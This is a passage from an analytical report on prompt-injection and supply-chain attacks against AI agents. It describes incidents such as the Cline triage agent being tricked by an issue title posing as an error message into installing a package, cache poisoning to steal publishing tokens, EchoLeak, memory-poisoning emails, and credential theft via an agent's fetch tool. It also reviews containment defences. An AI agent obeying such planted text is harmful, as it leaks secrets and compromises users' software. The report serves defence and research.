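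Early reports got the entry point wrong. Help Net Security repeated LiteLLM's initial suspicion that the attacker had exploited a recently patched vulnerability and found the tokens in log files. Jensen and Wang corrected that account a day later.

Of these cases, this one best fits the claim that one compromised agent can take over the whole pipeline. The attacker needed no prompt injection, because the platform's key gave access to a token that could do far more than the agents' job required. A token that could only propose changes would have left the attacker with much more work.

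### Configuration files that outlive the package

Removing a bad package doesn't undo what its code already did. On a coding agent's machine, that code can edit the files that control the agent. Many harnesses read two kinds of file at the start of a session. One contains standing instructions in plain language, such as how to run the tests. The other contains settings, which may list the tool servers to connect to, the actions that need a person's approval and the commands to run automatically.

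Suppose a hijacked package adds a sentence to the coding agent's instruction file, telling it to include a certain helper package in every new project. A week later, the company discovers the hijack, removes the package and updates its lockfile, but the added sentence remains. The model treats it as one of the operator's own rules, so it will probably give it more weight than the same sentence on a web page. The agent then installs the attacker's helper package, which reintroduces the malware.

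A change to the settings file doesn't depend on the model. If the file specifies a command to run whenever a session starts, the harness runs it. Malware could also add a hostile tool server or remove the need for approval before the agent runs shell commands.

Teams often share these files by keeping them in the project's repository. Once someone commits the altered version, other developers download it with the rest of the code, and their agents follow it too, even if those developers never installed the original package. Some code editors have a similar weakness because they can run a task when a person opens a folder. NewMaxx lists persistence in editors among the features of the May worm.

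Removing a malicious package can set off the malware again. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM advised users after the October attack not to start by running pip, because pip runs on Python and the malicious code ran every time Python started. Users had to delete the files directly from the command line. An operator who asked the coding agent to uninstall the package would probably have got the pip command that LiteLLM warned against.

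NewMaxx also describes the May worm as wiping files when someone revokes a stolen token. Socket advised victims to replace all their secrets immediately, starting with npm tokens. Both can be right if the victim first disconnects the infected machine and then replaces the secrets from a clean one whose agent configuration files weren't restored from the old machine's backup.

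## Incidents in which planted text reached agents in use

Most published cases of planted text reaching a real product are demonstrations, in which researchers find, test and report a flaw, and the company usually fixes it before the details come out. Fewer reports describe strangers' attempts against agents in use, and they don't show that any of the attempts worked. Attacks with real victims are rarer still. The best-documented possible case is an altered release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026, but nobody has publicly proved that planted text let the attacker in.

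### Cline's triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added another agent to triage issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. Within days, a security researcher had found a path from that agent to Cline's releases (Adnan Khan, *Clinejection*, 2026).

The triage agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. Its harness copied the title of each new issue directly into the prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool's error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. This combined the false error and the invented prerequisite from the laboratory experiments. The agent installed the package every time he tried this on a copy of Cline's repository, though he doesn't say how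 many times he tried. The strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark rarely worked on the same model on the first attempt, so a request that looks like part of the agent's task may be much harder to resist.

The package's install script could then run the attacker's code on the machine that hosted the triage agent. The maintainers had limited the agent's GitHub token to reading the repository and writing on issues, so the attacker couldn't change Cline's source code. But GitHub lets every automated workflow on a project's main branch read and write the same build cache, and Cline's nightly release process loaded its dependencies from that cache.

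The attacker couldn't overwrite the cached files directly, but GitHub discards the least recently used files when a cache grows past 10 gigabytes. Since November 2025 it has done this immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the real files, then save altered files under the same names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release process would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

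Those tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they also worked for normal releases. The two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, the nightly and normal versions of Cline's command-line tool belonged to the same package.

### The altered release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. He published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

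By then, somebody had probably tampered with the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release failed in an unusual way that matches the traces left by a public tool Khan had written to demonstrate cache attacks. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

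Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan says the team checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads.

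Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security firm, considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation of the case, objects to the low severity rating. The harm does seem to have been small, but only because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that steals passwords.

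The role of planted text is less certain than the theft of the token. The outside investigation, which its author did with an AI tool, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test text before he published his account and used it on the triage agent. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. If the token had leaked some other way, that would explain the bad release but not the tampering with the cache, so the path Khan described is the most likely explanation.

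### Where one permission would have ended the chain

Cline's triage agent had a shell, unlike the one in the fictional software pipeline, so the agent with the most exposed job also had one of the coding agent's most dangerous tools. The release process was ordinary software with no model. The attacker didn't need to get past a coding agent or a review agent, because they could go directly from triage to release through the shared cache.

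The earlier made-up calculation of the attacker's odds assumed that three agents had to make a mistake in turn. On Khan's path, only one step depended on a model's judgement, and the rest relied on how GitHub's cache and the publishing tokens normally work.

Several enforced permissions could have stopped the attack, at different points:

| Permission | What it would have prevented | What the attacker could still have done |
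|---|---|---|
| The triage agent can read files and handle issues, but has no shell | Running code from the helper package | Influenced the agent's replies and labels on issues |
| The release process can't load files from the shared cache | Theft of the publishing tokens | Run code on the triage machine and stolen its key for Anthropic's service |
| Nightly versions have their own package name and publishing accounts | An altered normal release | Published an altered nightly version |

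Removing the shell would have been best, because it stops the attack earliest and a triage agent hardly needs one. Rizwan says giving a model a shell while it reads outsiders' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline removed the triage agent altogether and promised that any replacement would be read-only.

Cline also stopped using caches in its release workflows and switched to trusted publishing. That would have prevented the release on 17 February, which relied on an old token. It might not have stopped an attacker already running code inside the release process, as the second LiteLLM attack showed. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors, which had its own repository and credentials, was never exposed.

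### EchoLeak and Manus

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal company data by sending an email. Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant emails and documents, so a stranger's email could end up in its context window beside private material. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs found the email could make Copilot leak anything in that window without the user doing anything in particular. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended version of a familiar attack, in which the model puts private data in a link to the attacker's server.

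Copilot alone met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, so the attacker didn't need a second agent. Strict access rules didn't protect the data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot is built to respect permissions, but the user was allowed to see the private data, and the attacker's email could influence what Copilot did with it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May without customers having to do anything. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

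In a case reported in October 2026, an email led to code execution in Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail. Salt Labs, a security research group, first sent Manus an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus recognised as malicious and warned the user about. The researchers then tried various ways of disguising their text and succeeded with an obscure style of JavaScript that uses very few different characters, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus ran the code on its own server, seemingly while trying to decode the text.

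Manus warned the user only after the code had run. The researchers used harmless test code, so they showed that an email could cause code to run in the agent's environment, but not that they could steal anyone's mail. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and say the attack no longer works. A check before the code ran would have been more useful than the warning, especially if it blocked all code taken from emails, however harmless the code looked.

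### Four findings from July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) groups four pieces of research as four ways of breaking AI agents that share one flaw. Only one is clearly an attack through planted text, so the four are less alike than the grouping suggests.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in personal agents that read their users' email and keep notes between sessions. The attacker gets no feedback, so the researchers trained a model in advance to write such emails, practicing on stand-in agents. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its visible reply, and later acted on the memory in a new session.

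The attack worked in 49 of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. Unlike MINJA's success rate, these figures cover the whole attack. The test used a real mail server and email add-on, but the inboxes were part of the experiment, so there were no victims. The test also assumed that users don't watch the agent's tool calls or read its stored notes. That is probably true of most users, particularly when the agent checks the inbox on a schedule while they are away. The attack still worked against several kinds of defence, and a company can't fix it with a small patch, because saving useful facts from emails is part of the product.

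Another of the four findings concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant offers nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. It starts a task when the user clicks a specific button on Anthropic's website. It doesn't check whether a person made the click, so any other browser extension that can run scripts on that site can fake the click. The attacker plants no instruction, because the task runs Anthropic's own prompt.

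According to The Hacker News (2026), an extension can take over the assistant only if it has access to Anthropic's site, and the user must approve the task unless they have switched from the default mode to "Act without asking". Constantin therefore overstates the danger in saying that any extension a user installs could quietly take over the assistant. The security firm Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. Companies usually fix such flaws before the public hears of them, but this one was still there on 14 July, eight versions later.

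The remaining two findings were about model poisoning, which is a separate route from planted text, and about connectors, which link assistants to other services. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reported that month that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* didn't involve an attack. It tracked connectors for six weeks and recorded changes such as new tools, new instructions to the model and new write access. One change every nine minutes comes to about 6,700 over the six weeks. Most were presumably routine, but an operator who approved a connector in June may have been running a more powerful one by July.

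### Flaws in the harness

In several cases, the model's mistake mattered less than what the harness did next. Elad Meged of Novee Security planted text in proposed code changes on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which used coding agents in standard configurations. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), the agent in such an attack takes shell commands from the description of the change, and the harness approves them because they look safe. The agent then posts the output in the discussion below, where the attacker can read any secret it contains.

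Anthropic's pipeline revealed secrets by approving a harmless-looking command and then posting the result of a test, though each step is reasonable on its own. Anthropic patched the pipeline several times, and Meged says he learned from each patch where to look next. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness did not enforce a restriction the operator had set. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, files written at one stage of a job could become trusted input at the next, much as Cline's release process trusted the cache.

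An attacker may not need to fool a model. In August 2026, researchers showed that agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel would accept forged tool requests, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). The software didn't check that the model had written the request, and in several attacks the model never ran. The access attackers needed varied by product, with Amazon's requiring a valid login, and they could use only the tools the agent already had. All three companies released fixes, but Amazon's open-source agent framework, Strands, still had a similar weakness in early August.

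### From one agent to every agent in the account

The clearest demonstration in a product that one foothold can be enough was on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where companies run their agents. In October 2026, Zenity Labs showed that planted text in one publicly accessible agent could lead to control of every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026).

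The agent had a tool for fetching web pages. The planted text made it fetch an internal address where Amazon's machines get their temporary credentials, and then send those credentials to the attacker. By default, these credentials allowed the holder to read, change and delete all the other agents, so the attacker could download the agents' code, read private conversations and alter the agents' memory.

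None of the other agents had to read the planted text, trust a message from the first agent, or even belong to the same pipeline. A review agent that checked every message would therefore not have helped, but a default role limited to the agent's own data would have stopped the attack from spreading.

In the ServiceNow case from November 2025, by contrast, the agents did recruit one another. Both cases are demonstrations by security firms, but together they show that one agent can affect others through messages or through shared permissions, so an operator has to check both.

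### Attempts in the wild

Many of the attempts found outside the laboratory are commercial promotion. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 examples of what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found the examples in links meant to plant instructions in an assistant's memory. The links came from 31 real companies in 14 industries.

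Khodayari and colleagues found a similar pattern on public web pages, where promotion was far more common than theft. The count shows that ordinary businesses consider planted text worth trying, but it doesn't measure how many assistants remembered the instructions or how many purchases they influenced.

### Which cases become public

Researchers publish the attacks that work. Salt Labs described the disguise that got past Manus after others had failed, but the failures alone would not have made the news. Most of these researchers also work for security firms, which benefit when agents look dangerous. Their cases are still good evidence that the attack paths existed, since the vendor usually confirmed them.

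Companies mostly disclose flaws they have already fixed. Anthropic had published no advisory about the forged clicks by mid-July, so outsiders learned of the flaw only because Manifold wrote about it. Bug bounties can also make a lasting weakness look like a series of small ones. Meged received a bounty for each way around Anthropic's checks, and thinks this encouraged the company to treat each as a separate, closed problem.

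Victims may not report an attack because they never find out about it. By Meged's last round, the secrets were leaving Anthropic's pipeline with no outgoing connection to the attacker and no log entry. An attack through memory is even harder to trace, since the harm may come weeks after the agent read the email. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak, though it may well be right.

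Researchers' successful attacks may make agents look easier to attack than they are, but there may also be more real victims than we know of, because some attacks go unnoticed. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

Cline's case was unusually easy to discover. The project's build logs were public, Khan already knew about the flaw and kept checking the logs, and the tampering made the nightly release fail visibly. If the logs had been private or the attacker more careful, investigators might have found only a stolen npm token. The summary of the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes an unauthorised release with a modified install script and doesn't mention an AI agent, so anyone counting prompt-injection incidents from such summaries would miss this one.

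## Experiments on limiting what one compromised agent can do

Experiments show that limiting a compromised agent's actions can help a great deal, so one foothold isn't always enough for an attacker. However, the strictest limits also stop agents from doing much of their ordinary work.

Researchers have studied ways of limiting what a compromised agent can do much less than ways of keeping attackers out. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in the work they reviewed, of which 247 were meant to prevent attacks and only 48 to contain them. They also found 660 claims that a particular safeguard helps against a particular attack. Of those claims, 278 had been tested, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in only 32.

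### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents planted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

TechSpot describes its parts as two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. Suppose a maintainer asks the coding agent to update a parsing library to whichever version fixes the crash in a certain bug report. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

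1. A planning model reads the maintainer's request but not the bug report. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the report, gets the version number from it and installs that version of the library.
2. A quarantined model reads the report and returns the version number. It has no tools, so planted text can make it return a wrong answer but can't make it act.
3. The interpreter runs the program. It labels the version number as coming from an untrusted source, and the label stays with the number wherever the program uses it.
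4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If only trusted data may determine what the agent installs, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the maintainer to confirm it.

The planted text can't make the agent send anyone a key, because the program has no such step. It can't change the library either, because the planning model wrote the library's name into the program. Without the labels, the planted text could still determine which version is used, possibly one that an attacker had hijacked. The labels prevent that, but also block the update when the bug report is genuine.

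Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in an independent test on GPT-5.2, reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. They used AgentDojo's 935 existing injections and 108 new attacks in which planted text imitates trusted data, such as a sender's name or the result of an earlier tool call. For example, a code change could come with a description that looks like a completed review.

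The existing injections worked only 0.2% of the time on an agent with no added defence, so they left CaMeL almost nothing to improve. The imitation attacks were much more successful:

| Defence | Imitation attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields, which attackers can't predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
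| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Of 96 ordinary tasks, the undefended agent completed 83 and the one with strict CaMeL completed 35. Few companies would accept that drop in a coding agent. The test itself may account for some of it, because Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user as well as its tool calls.

Strict mode also tracks influence that doesn't involve copying data. If a program sends an alert only when a bug report mentions a security flaw, the reporter controls whether the alert goes out, even if the alert contains none of the report's text. CaMeL's normal mode doesn't track this influence, and it let through 23.1% of the attacks. But Choi and colleagues also found a bug that removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the 23.1% is weak evidence of how well normal mode would work without the bug.

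Separating the two models without using labels let through 25.0% of attacks. IsolateGPT, which also fixes a plan in advance, let through 40.7%. A fixed plan is therefore not enough when the attacker can supply false data for its steps.

No successes in 108 attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%, and nobody designed these attacks to beat CaMeL. But CaMeL's result will probably hold up better than a filter's, because an attacker would have to find a bug in the interpreter or a gap in the policy.

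*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. It labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. If Ann and Bo may read one file, and Bo and Cy may read another, only Bo may read a summary of both. FIDES hides a tool's result from the main model only when reading the result would restrict what the agent may do next.

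FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but attacks succeeded without policy checks. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on OpenAI's o1. The basic agent seems to have worked under the same policies, so these gains don't show how much the policies reduce task completion.

How much these defences hinder an agent depends on the kind of work it does. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the tools return. Publishing an approved release is close to data-independent, but investigating an unfamiliar crash is not, because each step depends on the last error message. *AutoDojo* (2026) makes the related point that these defences need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

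Operators can recover some usefulness by removing the label from certain data, such as a version number in the expected format. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that reviewers need to examine exactly these exceptions. A note must also keep its labels when an agent saves it and reads it during a later task, a problem that *SPA* (2026) addresses.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a less demanding standard than banning all untrusted influence. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never follows instructions in untrusted text. Under this standard, an accurate version number from an untrusted source could affect an install without counting as a failure, because it would affect the reference agent too.

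### Six patterns for restricted agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They propose six restricted designs, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it:

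- **Action selector:** The agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text planted in the results can't reach it.
- **Plan-then-execute:** The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Planted text can still change their contents, such as the body of an email.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice. A hostile document can lie about itself but can't affect the other documents.
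- **Dual LLM:** The model with tools handles untrusted text only as named variables, which a model without tools fills in. An attacker can still influence the values.
- **Code-then-execute:** The agent writes a program before any untrusted text arrives. CaMeL is an example.
- **Context minimisation:** Software removes the user's prompt before the agent writes its answer, so a hostile user can't dictate the wording. The prompt can still affect earlier steps, such as a database search.

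These patterns don't suit coding agents well. In the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model turns outside code and documentation into a strict list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. This would keep the hostile forum post in the earlier example from reaching the coding agent, but it would also remove helpful explanations and code samples. The list may also fail to expose a malicious package, since it can describe the package's functions accurately.

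Asking a person to approve each install is less restrictive, but people get tired and approve things they shouldn't. A hijacked agent can also avoid asking for approval by writing code that needs the attacker's package. When the program fails, the person may install the missing package without suspecting anything.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

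- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft, but it also covers agents that change things, so it applies to a bad release.

The diagram that accompanied the rule labels any two properties together as "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost. That label is too reassuring, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may still do damage without access to anything its operator considers sensitive.

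Cline's triage agent shows how hard that judgement can be. Its token couldn't change the source code, so its maintainers could have believed that the agent followed the rule, but the agent could reach the build cache that the release process trusted. An operator who overlooks such a connection will apply the rule to an incomplete list of systems.

Meta states the rule for one agent's session, but like Willison's test, it has to cover every group of agents that can pass information to one another.

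In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can change sensitive systems, so it reads only data from approved authors. This restriction would exclude most public bug reports, and it wouldn't stop a hijacked dependency, which comes from an approved author. Meta does describe the rule as a supplement to restricting permissions, and warns that users may approve actions blindly.

### Four defences in a six-agent pipeline

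In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested containment across a whole pipeline of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator coordinated the other five, which retrieved filings, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output.

They tried 14 types of attack with 50 payloads each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. They then added four defences:

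- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, with a record of the task and the agents that contributed.
- Boundary filters check each message's format and length, and a classifier looks for instructions in it.
- Privilege scoping gives each agent access only to the tools its role needs, through a gateway that the model can't change.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern and flags differences, such as an unusual recipient.

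| Category of attack | Types | Success with prompt rules only | Success with the best single defence | Success with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (boundary filters) | 3.8% |
| Indirect, through tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (boundary filters) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (message signing) | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

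Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the categories by their number of attack types reproduces the 31.2%, but the same method gives a different result for the combined defence:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%.

The reported 4.2% is the average of the direct and indirect categories alone, so they may have left out the other two. This mistake would make the defence look worse. Some of the category figures also don't fit the described experiment, which is more worrying. With 50 payloads for each of four attack types, the average should be a multiple of 0.5%, which 1.2% isn't. Perhaps they ran extra trials or used a weighting they don't describe.

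The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The three models tested date from 2024. For each attack, the study reports the highest success rate among them, so 31.2% overstates how vulnerable a typical model was. The researchers revised payloads that failed against the prompt rules, but tested the new defences with a fixed set. An attacker who adapted to those defences would probably succeed more than 4.2% of the time, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge.

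They don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected pipeline completed. The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds, but the boundary classifier wrongly flagged harmless content 2.3% of the time. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a run, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.977¹⁵ = 29%.

### What signatures and permissions can do

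The 91% drop in attacks between agents, from 31% to 2.8%, is surprisingly large for message signing. In one of the four attack types in that category, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. Paul and Nandy say that injected text can't forge a signature, but this attack wouldn't need a forged one, because the agent can send its message through the normal channel and get a valid signature.

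A signature can stop an outsider from inserting a message or altering one on the way. It also helps investigators find out which agent sent a harmful message. But it doesn't show that the content is true or that the sender had the authority to make the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction for credentials, which can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

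The record of contributors could be more useful than the signature. A gateway could reject any release request whose history includes a public bug report, unless a person had approved it. This would work much like CaMeL's labels and have the same drawback, because many legitimate fixes begin with a public bug report and would also need approval.

Privilege scoping stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, which is almost guaranteed if the gateway works. With scoping alone, indirect attacks still succeeded 34% of the time, presumably because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use. In Choi's test, 22.2% of attacks still succeeded against Progent, which also shows how hard it is to write rules that allow a tool but forbid every harmful use of it.

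The Cline attack and the October attack on LiteLLM are stronger evidence for scoping than these percentages. The operators could have removed the triage agent's shell access and narrowed the permissions on the coding platform's token without hindering the agents' work much.

### Package safeguards and the time available

A lockfile protects a project only until the coding agent updates it, so it matters how often the agent looks for new versions. The bad LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were on PyPI for 152 minutes. An agent that looked for new versions once a day, at a random time, would have had a

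152 / 1,440 = 10.6%

chance of finding one. An agent that looked every two hours would have been certain to.

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. It uses the time in which researchers and other users may discover an attack:

| Bad release | How long it was available | Likely effect of a one-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoids it |
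| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Avoids it on PyPI; Docker images need a separate rule |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours before a clean version replaced it | Avoids it if the bad version is withdrawn within the day |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Several hours | Probably avoids it |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About a week before researchers exposed it | None; two weeks would probably have been enough |

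To protect people who wait before installing new versions, the registry has to remove or block the bad version, even after a clean one is published, because the bad version becomes old enough to install first. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes. If everyone waited, some attacks would take longer to discover. The March attack on LiteLLM, for example, was discovered because a user's machine crashed. The table includes only discovered attacks, and undiscovered ones may last much longer.

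Blocking install scripts works no matter how long a malicious release stays online, but only if the release uses an install script, as the Mastra and Cline releases did. It would not have stopped the malicious releases of LiteLLM or postmark-mcp.

A rule requiring provenance (signed build records) could have blocked the LiteLLM files that attackers uploaded directly to PyPI in March, if the project's genuine releases had included it. The rule would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious packages had valid provenance. Truong-Le and colleagues likewise conclude that a signature doesn't establish that a component is harmless.

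A sandbox that held no valuable keys and allowed connections only to approved servers could have protected users while the bad LiteLLM releases were online. It would have been less useful against postmark-mcp, because a mail tool needs permission to send mail.

Short-lived credentials give an attacker less time to use a stolen secret. In the October LiteLLM attack, credentials that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen ones. But malware on a running machine can use a credential immediately, and may be able to request new ones for as long as it keeps running.

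### Which defences apply to which routes

Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. This is convincing for detection, since a filter that reads prompts never sees what a package does. It doesn't apply to containment in the same way, because a sandbox can limit the damage from a fooled model and from malicious code alike. The table compares what each defence can do if it works as designed:

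| Defence | Planted text | Poisoned model | Malicious or hijacked package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection training and prompt filters | Stop many known attacks, but adaptive attackers can get through | Offer little protection, since a trigger can look harmless | Do nothing about code that runs at installation |
| Fixed plan with data labels | Stops untrusted data from controlling actions that the policy covers | Helps if the trigger is in untrusted text, but not if it is in the user's request | Can block an install, but not the package's code once it runs |
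| Message signing | Identifies the sending agent, even if an attacker has fooled it | Identifies the sending agent, but not the backdoor | Offers little protection if the code can use the agent's signing key |
| Privilege scoping | Limits the attacker to the agent's own tools | Limits each agent to its own tools | Helps only if the agent's system account and credentials are also limited |
| Lockfile and waiting period | Can stop a fooled agent from installing a very new package | Do nothing about the model | Avoid bad releases that somebody discovers in time |
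| Blocked install scripts | Remove one way for a fooled agent to run an attacker's code | Remove one way for a triggered agent to run an attacker's code | Stop code at installation, but not on import or at a later start |
| Provenance records | Do nothing about the text | Can show who published the model, but not what it learned | Can expose uploads from outside the build system, but not a hijacked build system |
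| Sandbox | Limits what the agent's commands can reach | Limits what the agent's commands can reach | Limits what the package's code can reach |
| Short-lived credentials | Limit how long stolen secrets remain useful | Limit how long stolen secrets remain useful | Limit how long stolen secrets remain useful, unless the code can request new ones |
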